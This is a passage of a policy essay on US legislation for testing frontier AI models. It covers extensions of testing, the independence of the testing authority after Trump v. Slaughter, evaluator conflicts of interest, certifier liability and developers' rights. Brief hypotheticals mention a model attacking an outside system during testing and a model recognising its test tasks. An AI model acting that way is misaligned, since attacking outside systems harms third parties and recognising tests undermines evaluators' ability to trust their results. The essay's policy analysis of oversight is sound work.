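| The result leaves both verdicts open | Wald's score is still between its limits at the end of the plan | The score reaches a limit, or the runs reach a new maximum |
| A new kind of serious failure appears late | The model first attacks an outside system on day 18 | A targeted search of a stated size |
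| The model changes during testing | The developer supplies a new checkpoint | A repeat of the tests the change could affect |

A general wish for more certainty would not qualify. Nor would a developer's late answers, for which stopping the clock is the simpler remedy.

The evaluator's written request would cover the question, the test and its cost, the existing evidence and why it falls short, the claim the new test could support, and the team available to run it. An evaluator requesting 3,000 more runs, for example, should state that finding no failures would rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, and how many of the runs are independent. The developer would have two working days to offer existing evidence that might make the test unnecessary, much as chemical companies can.

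The *Vinyl Institute* ruling creates a problem for AI testing, because an evaluator can't publish the details of a test for bioweapons skills. The law should let the authority send these details in a sealed annex to the reviewer, and to cleared staff at the developer, on the day of the request. The reviewer and any later court could then consider them, and the authority could not improve its reasons after someone objected.

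The reviewer should refuse a test as disproportionate if no plausible result would change the decision about release or safeguards. Otherwise, the reviewer should ask whether a cheaper or shorter test could answer the same question, as the FDA must. The reviewer should then weigh the drawbacks of delay against the harm that the test might prevent.

Evaluator B's invented request was for 15 more working days and $900,000. If each day of delay costs the developer and its customers $2 million, the whole extension costs $30.9 million. Suppose the test would catch a dangerous flaw 80% of the time, and missing the flaw would cause $1 billion in damage, the threshold for catastrophe in several of the US bills. The extension is then worth its cost if the chance of such damage without the test is above 30.9/(0.8 × 1,000), or about 4%. If delay costs only $200,000 a day, that minimum falls to about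 0.5%. This calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms, and nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe precisely. Writing the estimates down would still show the reviewer where the two sides disagree, which may well be about the cost of delay.

Every order should set an end date and a maximum number of runs. A second extension on the same question should require a new finding from the first, such as a fault in the test, because otherwise the evaluator is just hoping for a different result.

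The law has to set a default for cases where the extension ends without an answer. If the developer hosts the model on its own servers and can withdraw it, the law could allow a limited release with a required study, enforced through something like the FRONTIER Act's ad hoc assessments. This would resemble the FDA's approach. If the weights would become public, the developer should have to wait until it has better evidence, because nobody could reverse the release. The authority should publish both rules before testing begins, so that developers know which one will apply when they choose between a hosted and a downloadable release.

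## How to keep the authority independent and answerable

An official who can make a developer wait for more tests will come under pressure. A company losing money every day may ask the White House to step in, and a government that dislikes the official's decisions can replace the official or cut the staff. But an official may also hold up a model because of a political grudge or for fear of blame if something goes wrong. Rules that reduce one danger can increase the other, because protecting officials from dismissal also makes it harder to correct their bad decisions.

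### The Pentagon director's protections

Congress tried to shield the Pentagon's testing director from the officials whose weapons the office evaluates. Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, solely on fitness for the job and without regard to political affiliation. The director can raise concerns directly with the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval, and the officials who buy weapons have no authority over the office. The president's yearly budget must show the office's spending separately, so Congress can see a proposed cut and reject it. The office must also have "sufficient professional staff".

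The director reports to Congress by 31 January each year. In the report, the director has to assess every waiver of an agreed testing requirement, and also comments on how much money was available for tests. The armed services may comment on a draft, but the director can publish without their comments if they miss the deadline. If the report is classified, the director must also give Congress a version that it can release.

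The president can still dismiss the director at any time, and only has to tell both houses of Congress why.

These protections did little in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's civilian staff cut from 118 to 30. He wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that this work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee important programmes. Hegseth's concern about speed had some basis, since the armed services had complained to GAO about slow approvals. But fewer reviewers would probably approve plans faster only if they examined them less closely. GAO counted 454 programmes, so the cut would have raised the load from about four per civilian employee to 15.

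Hegseth reorganised the office without changing the director's legal powers. He could do this because the law doesn't say how many staff are "sufficient" and gives nobody a way to enforce the requirement. The office's separate budget entry didn't prevent the reorganisation either, since he acted by order in the middle of a budget year. An AI law could protect an authority better by setting a minimum number of technical staff for each supervised company and barring the parent department from spending the authority's budget on anything else.

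A president can also weaken an office by choosing its head carefully. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, written by a supporter of the testing office before the 2025 cut, describes repeated attempts to weaken it since 1983, some involving directors who authorised compromised tests and sent Congress incomplete or inaccurate reports. Such a director could have every legal protection and still fail at the job, so the rule about fitness depends on how strictly the Senate applies it.

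A duty to explain a dismissal is weak protection too. US law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with detailed reasons, before removing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a government department. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice. Judge Ana Reyes ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

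The official in charge of AI testing under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would start with less than the Pentagon's director has.

| Protection | Pentagon testing director | Under Secretary for AI Security |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By the president, with Senate consent, on fitness alone | By the Commerce Secretary |
| Removal | By the president, who must give Congress reasons | No rule |
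| Budget | Separate entry in the president's budget | No separate entry |
| Staff | "Sufficient professional staff" | No rule |
| Yearly report to Congress | Covers test funding and waivers | Covers safety incidents, without naming companies |

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* rules out

Congress used to have a stronger tool. It could give agency heads fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for serious failings. For example, the five commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

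In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He didn't accuse them of any of those failings, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld the FTC's protections. Members of at least eight independent agencies brought similar cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

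The Supreme Court settled the matter in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can't carry out the laws alone and so must be able to remove the people who do it for him. The Court held that the FTC's powers to write binding rules, investigate companies, judge cases itself and sue on the government's behalf were plainly executive, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

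The majority argued from accountability as well as history. Slaughter pointed out that Congress had relied on the old decision to create agencies insulated from the president. The Court answered that this insulation was the problem, because voters can't hold anyone responsible for an agency that the president doesn't control, and such an agency often ends up more obedient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson.

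An AI authority that licensed evaluators, wrote binding testing rules and blocked releases would do much the same work as the FTC, so Congress almost certainly can't protect its head from dismissal. The ruling doesn't affect the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, because they all put their regulator in the Commerce Department. But it closes off the most obvious way of making that regulator more independent later.

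### What Congress can still protect

The Supreme Court left some questions undecided. It noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and that institutions in the tradition of the country's early national banks might be different. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that on the same day the Court declined to let Trump remove a member of the Federal Reserve's board. A new AI regulator could not appeal to such a history. The Court also did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised tribunals outside the regular federal courts from removal.

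Those gaps suggest dividing the work. One body could run tests and publish the results but have no power to give orders. Its members might then exercise no executive power, and Congress could try to protect them with fixed terms. Nobody has tested this argument in court since the ruling, and it would weaken if the body could force a developer to hand over a model. The Commerce Secretary would keep that power and the power to delay a release. A president could still refuse the testers' request for more tests but would find it harder to hide the request.

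Congress could instead place the testing body under its own control, like GAO. The Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) bars an official whom Congress can remove from carrying out the laws, so this body, too, could only test and report. This arrangement would protect it better from the White House but leave it more exposed to whichever party controlled Congress.

The reviewer who rules on disputed extensions could sit on a small specialised tribunal. It would decide only the cases that a developer or an evaluator brought to it. That is closer to a court's work than a regulator's, although the constitutional question is open here too.

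Another option is a private regulator. Lau and colleagues recount a July 2026 Bloomberg report that the White House was considering an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers pay for and the SEC oversees. A cabinet secretary couldn't cut such a body's staff with a memo. But the companies it supervised would pay for it and might help to run it, which is a serious drawback when there are only about five of them. A private body also can't make final decisions on its own. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI version would likewise need a government official to confirm its orders, and the president could dismiss that official.

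So secure funding and publicity are the more dependable protections. A compulsory levy or a budget fixed for several years would make it harder to underfund the authority, though the PCAOB's experience shows that officials who approve the spending can still cut it. The law could also require the authority to publish, within a few days, every request for more testing and the reasons for any refusal, with dangerous details removed. A president could still overrule the testers, but would have to do it openly and before the launch.

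### Evaluators' money, jobs and outlook

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. The rules must make IVOs disclose their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. The official who signs each IVO report must also certify that the IVO has no conflicts. For the simpler yearly audits of whether a company has followed its own safety framework, the bill itself bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. The bill should apply both rules directly to IVOs, whose judgements matter more.

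It contains no ban on selling other services to a developer and no cooling-off period for people who move between testers and developers. American accounting law has had both since 2002. An audit firm may not keep the books or design the financial systems of a company it audits. The partner in charge must hand over after five years. If one of the auditors becomes the company's chief executive or finance chief, the firm can't audit that company for a year.

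Conflict-of-interest rules for AI evaluators would need to suit a tiny pool of experts. A ban on anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude some of the best candidates. The law could instead bar evaluators from assessing a company they had left within the past two years, and from joining one they had assessed within the past year. With five frontier developers, an evaluator who had recently left one could still assess the other four. Shares need a stricter rule, since a former employee may hold stock that would lose value if any leading AI company had to delay a launch. Evaluators should sell such shares before they start.

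The same rules should cover the officials who order tests and stop releases. Lau and colleagues report that in November House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had influenced his decisions about AI chip exports. The Democrats have not established that the holdings did, and a department spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in a related smuggling case. But a company ordered to delay a release would reasonably want to know what the official who gave the order owned.

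Publication rights protect an evaluator against the developer. Under the July bill, a developer could remove material from the public copy of an IVO's report only to protect a short list of interests, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It would have to describe what it had removed and why. If the Under Secretary or an attorney general thought it had removed too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the cuts and could read the full report. The IVO would have no right to ask for this review, although it would know best which cuts mattered.

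Disclosure forms cannot reveal that an evaluator has come to share a company's outlook. Kalkar and colleagues describe social ties between evaluators and frontier companies, and working inside a company could strengthen them. The Stimson Center warns that a Pentagon plan to place testing officials in weapons programmes from the start could lead to "Stockholm Syndrome". People who have helped to shape a design have a stake in its success. Nickolas Guertin, who ran the Pentagon's testing office, wanted realistic tests early, while changes were still affordable. METR's six people inside Anthropic may likewise notice problems sooner, but they may also come to see those problems as Anthropic's staff do.

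METR's harsh review of Anthropic's risk report shows that a shared background doesn't prevent criticism, but both groups may still have overlooked the same dangers. An authority could reduce that risk by asking evaluators to write down what they would look for before they read the developer's analysis. It could also rotate embedded staff and have people from other fields, such as weapons testers or microbiologists, repeat some randomly chosen tests without warning. GAO's yearly report on IVOs could examine social ties as well as financial ones.

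### When a certifier misses the danger

Fear of having to pay for a mistake may be an evaluator's strongest reason to be careful. But it can be hard for victims to make an inspector pay, as the case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows. PIP sold breast implants secretly filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell implants across the European Union. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit and never inspected the business records or had the implants tested. By the time French regulators stopped the sales in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

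PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, asked for €40,000. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or check business records. But if it had evidence that a product might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to investigate. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that June. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and a Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in 2021. The EU has since changed its rules to require certifiers of medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

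The July FRONTIER Act would give victims of an AI catastrophe much less chance than the French women had. An IVO that held a licence at the time of its assessment would be immune from any federal or state claim over the catastrophe. The only exception is for death or serious injury that the IVO caused by "willful misconduct", a term the bill borrows from a law protecting makers of emergency medicines. That law defines it as an intentional act for a wrongful purpose, without justification and in disregard of an obvious and very great risk. Victims would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and couldn't obtain the IVO's internal documents until a judge had refused to dismiss their case. An IVO that had followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

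An inspector like TÜV Rheinland, which trusted announced visits for ten years, would very probably be safe under this standard. So would an IVO that carelessly approved a model that later caused $1 billion in damage but injured no one, because the exception doesn't cover property damage.

There are good reasons to limit an IVO's liability. A small nonprofit couldn't pay $1 billion, and insurers might refuse to cover that risk at a price it could afford. With unlimited liability, few organisations would apply for a licence. Those that did would always have a reason to ask for another test, since the developer would bear the cost of the delay and the IVO would be liable for harm from anything it missed.

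Fathom thinks competing IVOs will answer for their results because the government can revoke a licence when their work "does not hold up in the field". That threat is real, but revoking a licence compensates nobody, and doing so after a disaster could mean admitting that the Under Secretary was wrong to approve the IVO's plan. A milder penalty would be easier to use when there are few IVOs, and the bill lets the Under Secretary write rules on when an IVO must take corrective action. Such action could include retraining, a repeat of the faulty assessment or a temporary ban on new clients.

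A limited form of liability would fit better than immunity. The law could adopt the Court of Justice's approach and make an IVO pay if it ignored evidence of a serious problem, up to a fixed amount that its insurance must cover. An IVO would have to pay if it approved a model that it knew had recognised its test tasks, but not if it followed a sound plan and missed an unforeseeable ability. The developer would remain responsible for the rest of the damage. Hashim and colleagues write that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people.

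### What a developer can demand

The July FRONTIER Act gives a developer substantial protection against an emergency order. The Commerce Secretary must describe the dangerous conduct in the order and state what would end the restriction. At a hearing, the developer is entitled to all the information the Secretary relied on. It may later ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order over the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. The Secretary must also send Congress a copy of every order within three days.

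If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asks for a hearing the same day, the Secretary must decide by 31 March. If the decision goes against the developer, the provisional order lapses on 7 April unless the Secretary has issued a final one. The developer can then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. The court may set the order aside if it is unlawful or arbitrary, a test under which the court defers somewhat to the Secretary's judgment.

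A developer could therefore wait five weeks before any judge looked at the facts. The June suspension of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, so an order of that length would end before a judge reviewed it. The bill also has a loophole. Courts normally can't review a provisional order until a final one follows, so a Secretary could stop a model for up to 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it in court. If the developer was launching against a close competitor, a 45-day stop could cause most of the damage that a hostile official wanted.

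Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval before an order takes effect, but that might be too slow in an emergency. A better compromise would let the order take effect at once and give the developer a hearing before a judge within a week. The judge could also rule on an order that had already ended, so that there would be a finding on record against any official who abused the power.

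The bill gives developers much less protection against extra tests. The Under Secretary could order an ad hoc assessment without giving written reasons, and the developer would have no special right of appeal. The developer would probably have to use the general law on challenging government agencies, a process that took more than two years in the case of the EPA's bird test. The harm would be modest because the assessment wouldn't hold back a release under this bill. If Congress let assessments block a release, developers would need the written request and the reviewer's ruling within days, and courts would need the power to check that the reviewer had followed the rules.

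Developers also need to know that their secrets are safe, and the July bill includes fairly serious protections. IVO reports and supporting files that reach the Under Secretary would be exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests, and the Under Secretary would have to set up a secure way to submit them. For the yearly compliance audits, a developer could ban copying and note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises. It would have less freedom with IVOs, because security rules for them must be reasonable and narrowly tailored. This difference makes sense, because an IVO that couldn't take notes would struggle to justify a request for more tests.

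The bill sets no fine for an IVO that leaks a secret. The IVO could lose its licence, and the developer could sue, because the immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without permission already face dismissal and up to a year in prison. Congress could extend that penalty to private evaluators who sell or deliberately publish a developer's secrets. The extended penalty would need an exception for evaluators who take evidence of danger to the regulator, an attorney general or Congress. The July bill has no whistleblower protections, and the threat of prison could deter the people with the most evidence from reporting it.
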